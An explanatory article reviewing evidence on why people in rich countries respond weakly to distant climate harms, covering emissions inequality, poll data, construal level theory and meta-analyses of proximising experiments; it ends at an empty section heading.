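# Why people in wealthy countries discount distant climate harms

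## What does it mean to discount distant climate harms?

People discount a distant harm when they give it less weight in a decision than they would if it happened nearby, soon, or to people like themselves. Economists mostly use the word for time, and a discount rate is the percentage by which the weight of a cost or benefit falls with each year of delay. Psychologists and philosophers also apply the idea to harms in other countries and social groups. Greenhouse gas emissions can cause distant harms because the gases mix through the whole atmosphere and much of the carbon dioxide stays there for centuries. Exhaust from a car in Ohio adds to heat and floods in other countries, including some that happen after the driver has died.

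People in rich countries (here, the high-income countries of North America and Europe) often respond weakly to distant climate harms. Discounting is only one of the possible causes.

### Who emits and who is harmed

Humanity emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about as much as in 2024, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) annual assessment covered in Carbon Brief's *UNEP: Opportunity has 'been lost' to meet 1.5C warming limit* (2026). The G20 group of large economies, excluding the African Union, accounts for 76 percent of the total, according to UNEP's summary, reposted by the blog Desdemona Despair as *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The G20 includes large middle-income countries such as China and India. China emits 32 percent of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, compared with 13 percent for the United States and 8 percent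 for India, according to *Global carbon budget* by the Australian science agency CSIRO.

Rich countries' share of greenhouse gas emissions looks larger over a longer period. In Working Paper 755, the Center for Global Development (2026), a think tank, attributed about half of all emissions since 1850 to the developed countries, and a much lower share of those since 1990. Emissions from the industrialised countries on the UN climate treaty's list fell by 31 percent between 1990 and 2024, excluding land use, the treaty's secretariat reported in *National greenhouse gas inventory data for the period 1990–2024* (2026). The Center for Global Development also found that counting emissions by consumption changed the developed countries' share relatively little. It was testing the common objection that rich countries have merely moved their factories abroad, since national figures normally count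 the emissions from imported steel in the country that made it.

The gap in emissions is wider between people than between countries. In *Climate Inequality Report 2025*, Chancel, Mohren and colleagues (2025) traced emissions to the people who consume the goods. The top tenth of the world's population accounts for nearly 47 percent of emissions, and the bottom half for 10 percent. The top tenth of emitters in the United States have an average footprint more than 40 times that of Nigeria's top tenth. The richest 1 percent account for 15 percent of emissions by this method, but for 41 percent of the emissions tied to private capital if those are assigned to the owners of polluting firms instead of the customers. Neither method is the single correct one, because shareholders and drivers both have some control over emissions.

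Chancel and colleagues report that the poorest half of humanity will bear around 74 percent of relative income losses from climate change by 2050, and the richest tenth about 3 percent. The researchers measured each loss as a percentage of the person's own income, so a farmer who loses a fifth of a tiny income counts for more than a lawyer who loses a hundredth of a large one. The rich lose more in dollars because they have more to lose, as the World Inequality Lab points out in *Climate, a Capital Problem*, a chapter of its 2026 report.

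National figures also show that rich countries are harmed by their own emissions and lose the most total output. Burke, Zahid and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying climate loss and damage consistent with a social cost of carbon*, estimated that US emissions since 1990 did about $500 billion of damage in India and $330 billion in Brazil, with wide ranges around both ($180 billion to $1.3 trillion for India). The worldwide total was $10.2 trillion, with about 30 percent of the damage in the United States and 14 percent in the European Union, according to Down To Earth's *US emissions caused over $10tn in global economic damage since 1990*.

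Deaths are distributed differently from dollar losses. The Climate Impact Lab, which models the effects of warming, projected in March 2026 that by 2050 shifting temperatures will cause about 391,000 additional deaths a year in lower-income countries and about 39,000 in higher-income ones, although the two groups will have roughly equal populations. The gap is due partly to climate and partly to wealth. Djibouti and Kuwait have similar climates, but the projected rise is 55 deaths per 100,000 people in Djibouti and 25 in Kuwait. Phoenix is projected to have 600 more deaths a year, and Faisalabad, Pakistan, 9,400 more. Death rates fall in some cold places because fewer people die of cold. In parts of Scandinavia, the projected fall is more than 70 per 100,000. These projections cover only the effects of temperature, not floods, storms or failed harvests.

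### Three kinds of distance

A death from heat in Faisalabad in 2050 is distant from a reader in Toronto in place, time and social group. These kinds of distance can occur separately in ordinary cases, but they are easy to treat as one because climate harms so often combine them.

Distance in place is the simplest kind. The 2022 floods in Pakistan did about 40 billion dollars of damage. For Canadians at the time, they were distant in place but not in time, and for a Canadian with cousins in Sindh they were also very close socially.

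A harm can also be near in space but distant in time. The extra deaths in Phoenix are close to home for an Arizonan but still decades off. Most of the damage from emissions, including past emissions, lies in the future. Burke and colleagues found that carbon dioxide already released may do at least ten times as much economic harm from now on as it has done so far. Someone who considers only present damage therefore overlooks most of the harm.

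Social distance can exist within a single city. An office worker may feel little in common with an undocumented farm worker living through the same heatwave a few streets away. Great-grandchildren, by contrast, are distant in time but close in kinship.

Psychologists often add a fourth dimension, how uncertain a harm seems. Construal level theory holds that people think more abstractly about anything distant on any of the four. The list here omits uncertainty because a person who thinks a flood is less likely expects less harm, and it is reasonable to give less attention to a smaller expected harm.

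### One refusal, four possible reasons

Suppose a charity asks a household in Ohio to pay 20 dollars a month towards flood defences abroad, where most of the need is. The World Inequality Lab notes that 89 percent of the people exposed to floods live in low- and middle-income countries. The household refuses, even though each payment would prevent 60 dollars of damage.

A household in a wealthy country may refuse to help pay for flood protection abroad because it underestimates the floods. It may know how bad they are but give each unit of harm abroad less weight than the same harm at home. It may care as much about foreign strangers as about strangers in the next town, but put its own bills ahead of both. Or it may think the money will achieve nothing, because officials will steal it or the river will rise anyway.

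A rough model makes the difference visible. Let *D* be the damage that the household believes the payment could prevent, *s* the share of this that it expects the scheme to deliver, *w* the weight that it gives to a dollar of damage abroad compared with a dollar of damage to a stranger at home, and *k* the number of strangers' dollars that it trades for one of its own. The household pays if

*D* × *s* × *w* > *k* × 20.

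The numbers below are invented.

| Household | *D* | *s* | *w* | *k* | Comparison | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle | 60 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60 against 20 | Pays |
| Underestimates the harm | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 15 against 20 | Refuses |
| Gives the harm less weight | 60 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 15 against 20 | Refuses |
| Puts its own costs first | 60 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 60 against 80 | Refuses |
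| Thinks the payment useless | 60 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 15 against 20 | Refuses |

The four refusals look the same to an observer, but only the household with the low *w* discounts in the strict sense, because only that household would treat an identical harm differently depending on where it occurs. The same definition applies to time and social group, where *w* is the weight given to a flood in 2080 relative to one next year, or to a flood among strangers relative to one among people like oneself.

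A household may refuse to fund a flood scheme abroad because it underestimates the damage, thinks its money would be useless, puts its own costs first, or discounts distant harms. To identify discounting, a charity could also offer a scheme in the household's own state, with the same proven damage and the same guarantee of success. Once households believe the damage figures and the guarantee, those that had underestimated the floods or thought their money useless will pay for either scheme. Those that put their own costs first will refuse both, and those that discount will pay only for the scheme at home. Without the proof and the guarantee, a household that trusts local engineers more than foreign ones might also prefer the local scheme, and this would look like discounting.

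The line between a low *w* (caring little about others in general) and a high *k* (caring much less about people who are further away) is partly a convention. Some psychologists use "social discounting" to describe how people give up less money for others who are more distant from them, and in that usage selfishness is just the steepest part of the decline. The two are still worth separating, because a household that would also refuse to help its neighbours isn't refusing because of distance.

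Measuring harm in dollars is another complication, because losing 60 dollars hurts a poor family far more than a comfortable one. The World Inequality Lab points out that one flood can wipe out years of savings for the poor but be a temporary setback for the wealthy. A household that counts dollars equally across the world may therefore think it is impartial while giving less weight to suffering in Pakistan than in Ohio. Income also matters when comparing generations. The Climate Impact Lab's projections assume that incomes will grow, and without that growth, projected temperature-related deaths would be seven times as high. A person who expects later generations to be richer and better protected is estimating a smaller harm, not necessarily giving less weight to later lives. The definition does not settle the moral question of whether giving those lives less weight would be wrong.

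Real households presumably combine these reasons. Suppose a household believes the damage is 40 dollars rather than 60, expects the scheme to deliver 60 percent of what it promises, and gives foreign damage a weight of 0.7. None of these values is extreme, but multiplied together they give 16.80 dollars, which is less than the 20 dollars the household is asked to pay, so it refuses. Fully correcting any one of the three would raise the result above 20 dollars. Each reason is therefore a cause of the refusal, in the sense that the household would have paid without it, and there is no good way to say what percentage of the refusal is due to discounting.

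### How researchers measure the response

Researchers cannot observe *w* directly. They see only questionnaire answers or sums of money, and each measure reflects a different mixture of the four reasons.

Stated concern requires the least commitment from respondents. Surveys measure it by asking how worried people are about climate change, usually on a four- or five-point scale. Reporting worry requires no sacrifice, so answers mostly don't reflect what action would cost respondents or their doubts about whether it would work. The question also tempts people to give a respectable answer. Answers about policy support, such as whether one favours a carbon tax, do reflect personal costs, along with party loyalty and trust in the government that would collect the tax.

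Willingness-to-pay questions ask people how much they would pay without collecting the money, and people tend to name larger sums when the payment is hypothetical. To get around this, experimenters give participants real money, say 10 dollars, to divide between themselves and a climate charity. But the stakes are low, and a participant may keep the money out of distrust of charities. Votes have larger consequences but are hard to interpret, because a candidate stands for many things besides climate policy and a secret ballot prevents researchers from matching votes to voters. A referendum on a single climate measure avoids only the first problem.

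Someone can be very worried about climate change, support a carbon tax and donate nothing without being inconsistent. A weak result on one of these measures is therefore poor evidence of a weak response in general.

### Correlation, experiment and the size of an effect

Suppose a survey finds that people who think of climate change as a faraway problem are also less willing to pay to address it. The feeling of distance may reduce their willingness. Or people who dislike climate policy and do not want to pay may come to describe the problem as far away. A third factor, such as political party, may also produce both answers. The survey data look the same in all three cases. Statisticians can adjust for factors such as party, age and income, but only if they were measured.

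To test whether distance affects how people respond to climate harms, researchers can randomly assign them to read one of two texts, for example about a flood in their own region or a similar flood abroad, and then ask both groups for money. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in party, income and all other traits, including unmeasured ones. If one group gives more by a margin too large to be chance, the difference between the texts caused it. It is harder to tell which difference mattered, because a story about a local flood may also be more vivid or more relevant to the reader's own house. Most such experiments also measure people's responses minutes after they read, and an effect can fade within days.

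Research on this topic often reports the correlation coefficient *r* and its square. The coefficient describes how closely two measures move together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1. Its square is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so an *r* of 0.3 corresponds to 9 percent. If felt closeness and concern had an *r* of 0.3, and both followed the usual bell curve, about 60 percent of the people with above-average closeness would also have above-average concern, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated.

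The other number, *d*, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual scores. If concern on a 100-point scale has a standard deviation of 25, and a message raises the average from 60 to 65, *d* is 5 divided by 25, or 0.2. By convention, researchers call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The corresponding values for *r* are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. At a *d* of 0.2, the two groups' scores overlap almost entirely, and a random person who saw the message has only about a 56 percent chance of scoring higher than a random person who did not.

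The effect-size labels are a poor guide to practical importance. If half of an electorate favoured a flood fund, and a message raised underlying support by a *d* of 0.2 that lasted until polling day, about 58 percent would favour it, enough to decide most referendums. The same *d* on a worry scale might not change anyone's behaviour. A large sample can also make a tiny effect statistically significant, which means only that chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large.

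## Do people in rich countries see climate change as a distant problem?

The usual explanation for the weak response to climate harms is that they feel remote, a feeling psychologists call psychological distance. Ben Newell, a psychologist at UNSW Sydney, describes the standard image of climate change in the university's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* as a lone polar bear on a shrinking block of ice, far from most people who see the photograph. If psychological distance were common, many people would tell pollsters that climate change is happening somewhere else or has not started yet.

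Polls suggest that most people see climate change as happening now and nearby. Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute reached this conclusion in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (2023), after reviewing 27 opinion polls from places including the United States, Britain, China, Australia and the EU. Newell points out that almost half of Americans in a 1997 poll already thought climate change was under way. Van Valkengoed et al. separately question whether seeing climate change as distant makes people do less about it.

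The evidence for a majority is weaker than the total of 27 polls suggests. *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat* (Reynolds, 2024), a summary for the British Psychological Society, reports that in 12 of them a consistent majority thought climate change was already occurring in their country and local area, or would be within a few years. Some of the other 15 presumably asked different questions. The answers also depend heavily on the wording. In one poll, 82 percent of Europeans and 76 percent of Americans said climate change was having an impact on their everyday lives, but in a British poll only 21 percent said it had already affected them significantly. Someone who had been through one uncomfortable summer might say yes to the first question and no to the second.

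### Who Americans think will suffer

Yale and George Mason universities have polled Americans about global warming since 2008. In their April 2026 poll of 1,068 adults, 47 percent thought global warming was harming people in the United States right now, and 46 percent said they had personally experienced its effects (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2026, *Climate Change in the American Mind*).

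But many of the other Americans doubt the warming itself. Sixty-eight percent of Americans think global warming is happening, 16 percent think it is not, and 16 percent don't know. If everyone who sees present harm also accepts that the planet is warming, then about seven in ten of those who accept it think it is already harming Americans. The rest, roughly 21 percent of the population, think the harm is elsewhere or in the future, or aren't sure about it. A sense that the harm is distant can be an obstacle for this group, but the 32 percent who do not say that warming is happening have a more basic reason to ignore it.

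Leiserowitz and colleagues also asked how much harm people expect climate change to cause different groups. YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful* reports answers to a similar question from 1,126 adult citizens surveyed in December 2025. YouGov's measure was stricter because it counted only people who expected a large amount of harm within 50 years. Each figure is a percentage of the people surveyed.

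| Harm to | Leiserowitz and colleagues: a moderate amount or a great deal | YouGov: a large amount within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 45 | 16 |
| Their family | 49 | not asked |
| Their community | 51 | 21 |
| People in the United States | 58 | 34 |
| People in developing countries | 62 | not asked |
| The world's poor | 64 | not asked |
| Future generations | 68 | not asked |
| The world | not asked | 41 |

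The shares rise with distance in both columns. Since 68 percent expect harm to future generations and 45 percent expect harm to themselves, at least 23 percent of Americans must expect future generations to suffer without expecting to suffer much themselves. YouGov also found that 47 percent expect to see catastrophic effects of climate change in their lifetime, compared with the 16 percent who expect large harm to themselves. Many Americans seem to expect a disaster within their lifetime that mainly harms other people.

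Polls differ on how many Americans expect climate change to harm them personally. Verasight's *Personal harm from climate change feels likely to half of Americans* (2026) reports that 51 percent of 1,000 American adults surveyed in March 2026 expected at least a moderate amount of personal harm, and 42 percent expected little or none. The 51 percent is six points above the figure from Leiserowitz and colleagues a month later. Samples of this size can easily differ by a few points by chance, so the two figures are not good evidence of a trend.

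National averages hide a wide political split. In a March 2026 Pew Research Center poll, reported in Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026), only a fifth of Republicans and people who lean Republican said climate change is harming people. YouGov found that 73 percent of Democrats but only 20 percent of Republicans expect to see catastrophic effects of climate change in their lifetime. Distance can't easily explain such a wide gap between people who live in the same country and have much the same weather.

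These answers are also relevant to the household in Ohio that refuses to pay for flood defences abroad. They are about the damage a household expects (*D*), not the weight it gives to damage abroad (*w*). More Americans expect harm to people in developing countries than to themselves, and they are right in relative terms, because poorer people stand to lose a larger share of their income. So the polls give little support to the idea that most Americans overlook harm abroad. They don't show how bad people think that harm will be, since a household could answer "a moderate amount" and still greatly underestimate the flood.

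### Europe

In the 2025 Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, 85 percent of respondents called climate change a serious problem for the world, but only 38 percent felt personally exposed to environmental and climate-related risks, according to the European Commission's *Citizen support for climate action* (2025). That share is rising, and it was more than half in eight member states, particularly in southern Europe, Poland and Hungary.

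Experience of climate hazards looks far more common in a 2025 online survey by the EU agency Eurofound. Four in five of its more than 27,000 respondents across Europe had experienced at least one climate-related impact in the previous five years, according to the European Environment Agency's analysis, *Overheated and underprepared*. But the list of impacts included wind and mosquito or tick bites, along with heat, floods, wildfires and water scarcity, so someone could report an impact and reasonably feel in no danger.

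Concern within Europe roughly follows the actual hazards, and many northern Europeans presumably see extreme heat as distant because they face less of it. In Eurofound's *Overheated and underprepared*, more than 60 percent of people in southern Europe reported deep concern about future extreme temperatures, over twice the share in the north. Wildfires or their smoke had affected 41 percent of respondents in Greece and 35 percent in Portugal, against a European average of 8 percent.

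### Why people rate their own risk lower

Psychologists call the tendency to think that others face more danger than oneself the self-other discrepancy. In *Meta-analytical evidence of a self–other discrepancy in climate change-related risk perceptions*, Sandlund, Bergquist and Bjälkebring (2026) pooled 60 datasets from earlier studies, with 83 effect sizes from 70,337 people in 17 countries. In 81 of the 83 cases, people rated their own climate risk as lower than other people's. The average gap was medium-sized by the usual labels (*d* = −0.54, 95 percent confidence interval −0.68 to −0.39), where a negative value means that people rated their own risk lower.

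Press coverage from the University of Gothenburg, *Most people believe climate change primarily affects others* (2026), reports that 65 percent of participants rated their own risk as lower than that of others. This figure is probably the effect size in another form, not a count of participants. A *d* of 0.54 implies a 65 percent chance that a randomly chosen rating of one's own risk is lower than a randomly chosen rating of other people's.

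The gap was smaller when people compared themselves with specific individuals, such as neighbours, and larger when they compared themselves with their compatriots or humanity. It was also smaller in high-risk regions, such as parts of Asia, and largest in Europe. The two exceptions among the 83 cases were groups of farmers in China and South Korea who had directly suffered the effects of climate change.

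People can see climate change as close and still think it is closer to others, so the self-other discrepancy is compatible with the polls that van Valkengoed and colleagues reviewed. Suppose a woman in Lyon rates her own climate risk at 6 out of 10 and the average human's at 8. She would count among the majority who tell pollsters that climate change is happening here and now, and also as an example of the self-other discrepancy, because she rates her own risk 2 points below the average.

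### When the lower rating is correct

A European who rates her own risk below the world average may be right. The Climate Impact Lab projects that most of the additional deaths from changing temperatures will be in lower-income countries, and that death rates in parts of Scandinavia will fall. Magnus Bergquist, who worked on the meta-analysis, says in the university's press release that the studies did not measure people's actual risk, so they cannot show whether any individual is too optimistic.

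A lower rating is harder to defend when people compare themselves with their compatriots, but many of them could still be right. Suppose a town has ten people, nine on a hill and one beside the river. Each person on the hill has a 1 percent chance of being flooded this year, and the person by the river has a 31 percent chance. The average risk is 4 percent, so nine of the ten can correctly say that they are safer than average. A study could therefore find that most people rate their risk as below average without anyone being wrong.

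Yet the average of the ten correct ratings is also 4 percent, the town's true average. If all ten people knew their own risk and the town's, their average rating for themselves would equal their average rating for the town. Sandlund, Bergquist and Bjälkebring did find a gap in averages, including when people compared themselves with compatriots. So either some people misjudged the risk, or the participants were safer than their country as a whole, or they were thinking of the most vulnerable people when they rated "others". The last possibility seems likely in at least some surveys. Climate change harms "people in the United States" even if it harms only those on the Gulf Coast, so a careful resident of Minnesota could expect harm to Americans and none to herself.

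The smaller gap for neighbours fits both readings. Neighbours live near the same river, so a person who judges risk accurately should rate theirs much like her own. But neighbours are also easier to picture than the average citizen, and a vague figure may be easier to imagine as careless or unlucky. Accurate judgement could explain why Europeans rate their own risk well below humanity's, but not why they also rate it below their compatriots'.

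Some Europeans who feel safe from climate change are probably mistaken. In the Eurofound survey, over 38 percent of respondents could not afford to keep their home adequately cool in summer, and one in five had none of the listed protections, such as shading, air conditioning or insurance against extreme weather. National averages overstate how well a country's wealth protects some residents, such as pensioners in overheated flats.

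### Does concern fall as countries get richer?

People in more developed countries are more likely to see climate change as a threat, according to PreventionWeb's *A climate mismatch* (2024), which ranked 142 countries by the UN's index of health, education and living standards. This is the opposite of what we would expect if comfort made climate change feel remote. The data come from the World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. The poll asks whether climate change is a very serious threat, a somewhat serious threat or no threat to people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. Death rates related to climate change will probably rise in eight of the ten least worried countries, but may fall in nine of the ten most worried.

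Part of the reason is that many people in poorer countries have heard little about climate change. Cologna, Meiler and colleagues (2025) note in *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* that awareness of climate change, and belief that humans cause it, are still relatively low across African countries. A farmer may know that the rains have failed without having an opinion about climate change. But the share of people worldwide with no opinion has fallen sharply since 2019, and three in four adults now see climate change as a very or somewhat serious threat, the highest level so far, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The hidden consensus on climate change* (2026).

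Intense concern about climate change seems to peak in middle-income Latin America rather than in the poorest or richest countries. Nearly three-quarters of South Americans called climate change a very serious threat in a 2023 poll, compared with about half of Europeans, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Extreme weather shapes climate change perceptions worldwide*. Gallup found that the share in high-income countries was 49 percent in 2025, the first time it had fallen below half.

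Other measures rank the countries differently again. Cologna and colleagues found the strongest support for climate policies in Africa and Asia, average support in Britain, and below-average support in Czechia, Finland and Norway. *International Opinion on Global Threats*, a Pew Research Center report on a spring 2025 survey of 25 countries, found that around eight in ten people saw climate change as a major threat in France, Japan and South Korea, which are rich, and in Argentina and Brazil, which are less so. Fewer than half did in the United States, Israel (24 percent) and Nigeria. A country's income would not help much in predicting its position on this list.

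Wealth does not seem to reduce concern within countries either. Cologna and colleagues found that people with higher incomes and more education were more likely to support climate policies, as were younger and more left-leaning people. However, people may support a policy without being willing to pay for it.

Experiencing extreme weather does not necessarily make climate change feel close, at least when countries are compared. The Reuters Institute's *Climate change and news audiences report 2024* covers online surveys in eight countries in November 2024. More than half of respondents in Pakistan had experienced severe floods. Yet 40 percent there saw serious climate impacts, down eight points from a year earlier, compared with 52 percent in Japan and 68 percent in Brazil. The Pakistani sample left out people without internet access, who are often poorer and more rural, so the true figure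 could be quite different.

Pew found that the share of people who see climate change as a major threat fell significantly between 2022 and 2025 in many of the high-income countries it surveyed in both years. Rising wealth cannot explain much of this decline, because incomes do not change enough in three years. War and the cost of living have more plausibly drawn attention away from climate change. In the 2025 Eurobarometer, Europeans ranked armed conflict, as well as poverty, hunger and lack of drinking water, ahead of climate change among the world's problems, and ranked the economic situation level with it. However, the Reuters Institute found that over two-thirds of people in each of the eight countries it surveyed were concerned about the effects of climate change, and that this had been stable for three years.

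People in rich countries tend to underestimate one another's concern about climate change. The Lloyd's Register Foundation found that those who consider it a very serious threat tend to think far fewer of their compatriots agree than actually do, and in ten countries the gap is more than 30 percentage points. Newell worries that experts add to this error by repeating that the public sees climate change as distant. Someone who believes everybody else considers it a future problem may see little point in acting now.

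### Does living through extreme weather change people's views?

In the 2023 World Risk Poll, people who had experienced a climate-related hazard in the previous five years were more likely than others in the same country to call climate change a very serious threat. *Climate hazard experience linked to increased climate risk perception worldwide* (Dablander, 2025) analysed responses from 128,093 people in 142 countries and found this pattern for all eleven types of hazard. Experiencing a heatwave made about as much difference as having a university education, which is one of the strongest known predictors of climate awareness.

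Countries with more disasters are not reliably more worried about climate change, according to the University of Amsterdam's account of the study, so the link between hazards and worry disappears at the national level. About two in ten Europeans reported a hazard, according to the same account, the lowest share of any region. That is far below the four in five in the Eurofound survey, which covered a wider range of hazards, including wind and insect bites. Dablander's comparison also has a weakness, because people who already worry about climate change may be more inclined than their neighbours to report the same hot week as a hazard.

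Cologna and colleagues avoided that problem by estimating exposure with a computer model of climate risk instead of asking people about it. For each country, they calculated the average share of the population exposed each year, over the past few decades, to each of seven hazards: river floods, heatwaves, European winter storms, tropical cyclones, wildfires, heavy rain and droughts. They then combined the results with a survey that asked 71,922 people in 68 countries how strongly they supported five climate policies. The share who very much supported a policy ranged from 82 percent for protecting forests and land to 22 percent for higher taxes on carbon-intensive foods such as beef.

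Respondents to the same survey rated how much climate change had increased the impact of extreme weather in their country, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). The researchers call this subjective attribution. The average was 3.80, and ratings were highest in South America and lowest in northern Europe and Africa.

For five of the seven hazards, a country's exposure did not predict support for climate policies. People in countries with more wildfires were somewhat more supportive and people in countries with more heavy rain somewhat less, but neither result held after accounting for land area and how many people in each country believed in climate change. Attributing extreme weather to climate change did predict support, even after the same adjustments. This link was stronger than the world average in North America, Australia and several European countries. Support for climate policies therefore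 appears to depend less on exposure to extreme weather than on what people think caused it.

The study's design weakens its result about exposure. The survey was anonymous, so Cologna and colleagues could not tell whether any respondent had been near a flood. Exposure varied only between countries, so although the main models included about 47,000 people, they had only 65 countries to compare when estimating its effect. Almost everyone had experienced heatwaves and heavy rain at some point, which left little variation to study. The finding is therefore compatible with Dablander's, because disasters may change the views of the people they strike without changing a nation's average much.

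The link between attributing extreme weather to climate change and supporting climate policy may not be causal. People who do not believe in climate change will not blame it for a flood and will rarely want a carbon tax, so the two answers would be correlated even if thinking about floods had no effect on anyone. The survey did not ask individuals whether they believed in climate change, so it cannot rule this out. The researchers also note that support for climate policy may come first and lead people to attribute extreme weather to climate change. They call for studies that follow the same people over time.

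Attributing disasters to climate change also did not consistently strengthen the effect of exposure. For heatwaves and tropical cyclones, exposure was more strongly tied to policy support among people who blamed climate change. For droughts, floods and wildfires, support rose with exposure among people who saw little link to climate change, while those who saw a stronger link were supportive wherever they lived. This second pattern suggests that disasters may have the most potential to persuade people who are not yet convinced, although the study cannot show that they do.

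People who see more danger from climate change do not always do more about it. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, a University of Cambridge study found that experiencing floods or heatwaves made people in Britain more likely to think climate change would affect the country within 30 years. On average, though, it had no great effect on their concern or environmental behaviour.

Voting is a tougher test than a questionnaire, and politics matters there too. Hazlett and Mildenberger (2020), cited by Cologna and colleagues, found that exposure to wildfire increased pro-environment voting in Democratic areas of the United States but not in Republican ones. This suggests that living near a climate harm is not enough on its own to change how people vote.

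## Does feeling distant from climate change make people care less?

Most people in rich countries already think climate change is happening near them, but a large minority do not. Many campaigners and psychologists have assumed that feeling distant from climate change weakens people's response to it. If so, presenting it as local, current or personal, which researchers call proximising, should strengthen that response.

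People who feel climate change is distant do less about it, on average, than people who feel it is close. But when researchers try to make it seem closer, people's willingness to act barely changes, and psychologists disagree about why.

### What construal level theory predicts

Most experiments on proximising start from construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman set out in a widely cited 2010 paper. The theory begins with the fact that we directly experience only what is happening to us, here and now. To think about anything else, such as next year's holiday or a flood in Pakistan, we have to form a mental picture, which Trope and Liberman call a construal.

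Their central claim is that people think about things more abstractly the more distant they are, keeping the main point and dropping the detail. *Abstract Mindsets Increase Believability of Spatially Distant Online Messages* gives the example of being environmentally friendly. A person can think of this abstractly, in terms of why to do it (making the world a better place), or concretely, in terms of how (saving water, cycling and recycling).

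The theory then links abstraction to decisions. *Construal Level Theory and Psychological Distancing* (Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an invitation to a protest. People consider how much they care about the cause if the protest is a year away, but may think about whether the place is convenient if it is tomorrow.

The same reasoning applies to climate policy. Suppose a Canadian homeowner hears that her province will ban new gas boilers in 20 years. She will probably judge the ban by her general views on climate change and government. If the ban starts next month, she will think about the price of a heat pump and where to put it. A committed environmentalist might therefore support the distant ban and resist the near one. Her neighbour, who dislikes regulation on principle but would save money with a heat pump, might oppose the distant ban and support the near one.

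So the theory predicts that nearness changes what people base their decisions on, not that it makes them care more. Keller, Marsh and colleagues (2022) likewise argue in *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change* that people who feel close to an issue rely more on concrete information such as costs and benefits, while people who feel distant rely more on values and political ideology.

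*"Proximising" climate change reconsidered* (Brügger, Morton and Dessai, 2016) reports two experiments that varied how distant climate change seemed. Participants who focused on distant climate change relied more on their scepticism when they judged the risk and decided what to support. Those who focused on climate change close to them relied more on fear. If this is right, making climate change seem closer should work on a person who doubts the science but is frightened of floods, and it should backfire on a person who accepts the science but feels no fear. In a mixed audience, the average response might not change at all.

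The evidence about fear is weaker than the evidence about scepticism. Brügger, Morton and Dessai found that fear mattered more close up when they used the fear that participants reported, but not when they manipulated fear themselves. People who report a lot of fear may differ from others in many ways, so fear may not have caused this pattern.

The claim that distance makes thinking abstract is also in doubt. In *Effects of psychological distance on mental abstraction* (2026), Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues tested it with 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions, each randomly assigned to a task about distance in time, place, social group or likelihood. For distance in place, the 95 percent confidence interval for *d* was −0.03 to 0.11, while the original study found an effect of 0.55. The effect of likelihood was also close to zero (*d* = 0.03). Social distance appeared to make people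 think less abstractly, the opposite of what the theory predicts (*d* = −0.27). But the abstract and concrete answers also differed in how positive they sounded, and the effect vanished when the researchers controlled for this.

If distance does not make people think abstractly, construal level theory cannot explain why they neglect distant climate harms. Feeling distant could still weaken concern in a simpler way, for instance by making the problem seem irrelevant. Researchers can test this possibility directly, whether or not the theory is right.

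### Surveys link distance to inaction

An influential early British survey by Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2012) included the statement that climate change mostly affects areas that are far away. According to the literature review in *Distance to climate change consequences reduces willingness to engage in low-cost mitigation* (Heinz, Koessler and Engel, 2023), people who saw climate change as more distant were less willing to act.

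In the same survey, people who expected climate change to harm developing countries were more concerned and did more about it. On the popular account they should have been less concerned, because those countries are geographically and socially distant for most British people.

The two results conflict only if distance is a single scale from "here" to "there". A person can expect severe harm in both places. Saying that climate change *mostly* affects faraway places implies that it does little harm at home, but saying that it will harm developing countries does not. Keller and colleagues criticise survey questions about whether impacts are mostly near or mostly far, because a person who expects harm everywhere has no good way to answer them.

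In another study, which Heinz and colleagues also describe, Brügger and colleagues separated the two beliefs. People who saw a high risk either at home or far away were more likely to support climate policies and to plan to cut their own emissions, but perceived risk far away was the better predictor. Expecting harm abroad therefore seems to accompany action, while doubting harm at home accompanies inaction, perhaps because people who doubt it often expect less harm in total. In the Ohio household example, this would be a difference in the damage the household expects (*D*), not in the weight it gives to damage abroad (*w*).

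### The gap between surveys and experiments

Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2026) tested the popular account most directly in *Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action?* by pooling the surveys and the experiments separately.

| | Correlational studies | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do people who feel more distant act less? | Do people act more after an attempt to reduce distance? |
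| Studies | 40 | 34 |
| Effect sizes | 82 | 84 |
| Participants | 36,305 | 57,855 |
| Average *r* | −.24 | .03 |

The signs differ because the first figure relates action to distance and the second relates action to an attempt to *reduce* distance. Both signs are therefore what the popular account predicts.

An *r* of −.24 is a modest link. Felt distance accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in climate action, and about 58 percent of people who feel closer than average also do more than average, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. The experimental effect is much smaller, with an *r* of .03, or a *d* of about 0.06. A random person who received a message meant to make climate change feel closer has about a 52 percent chance of scoring higher on climate action than a random person who did not.

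Langlais and colleagues found that results varied widely around these averages, though somewhat less in the experiments than in the surveys. In surveys, distance was more closely related to action that cuts emissions than to action that adapts to their effects. Experiments had larger effects when they changed several kinds of distance at once. Checks for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results over null ones, did not change the overall findings. Neither participants' vulnerability to climate change nor the year of the study explained the variation.

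In 2023, van Valkengoed and colleagues concluded, without pooling study results, that reducing psychological distance does not reliably increase climate action. The meta-analyses support that conclusion.

### Why the two results differ

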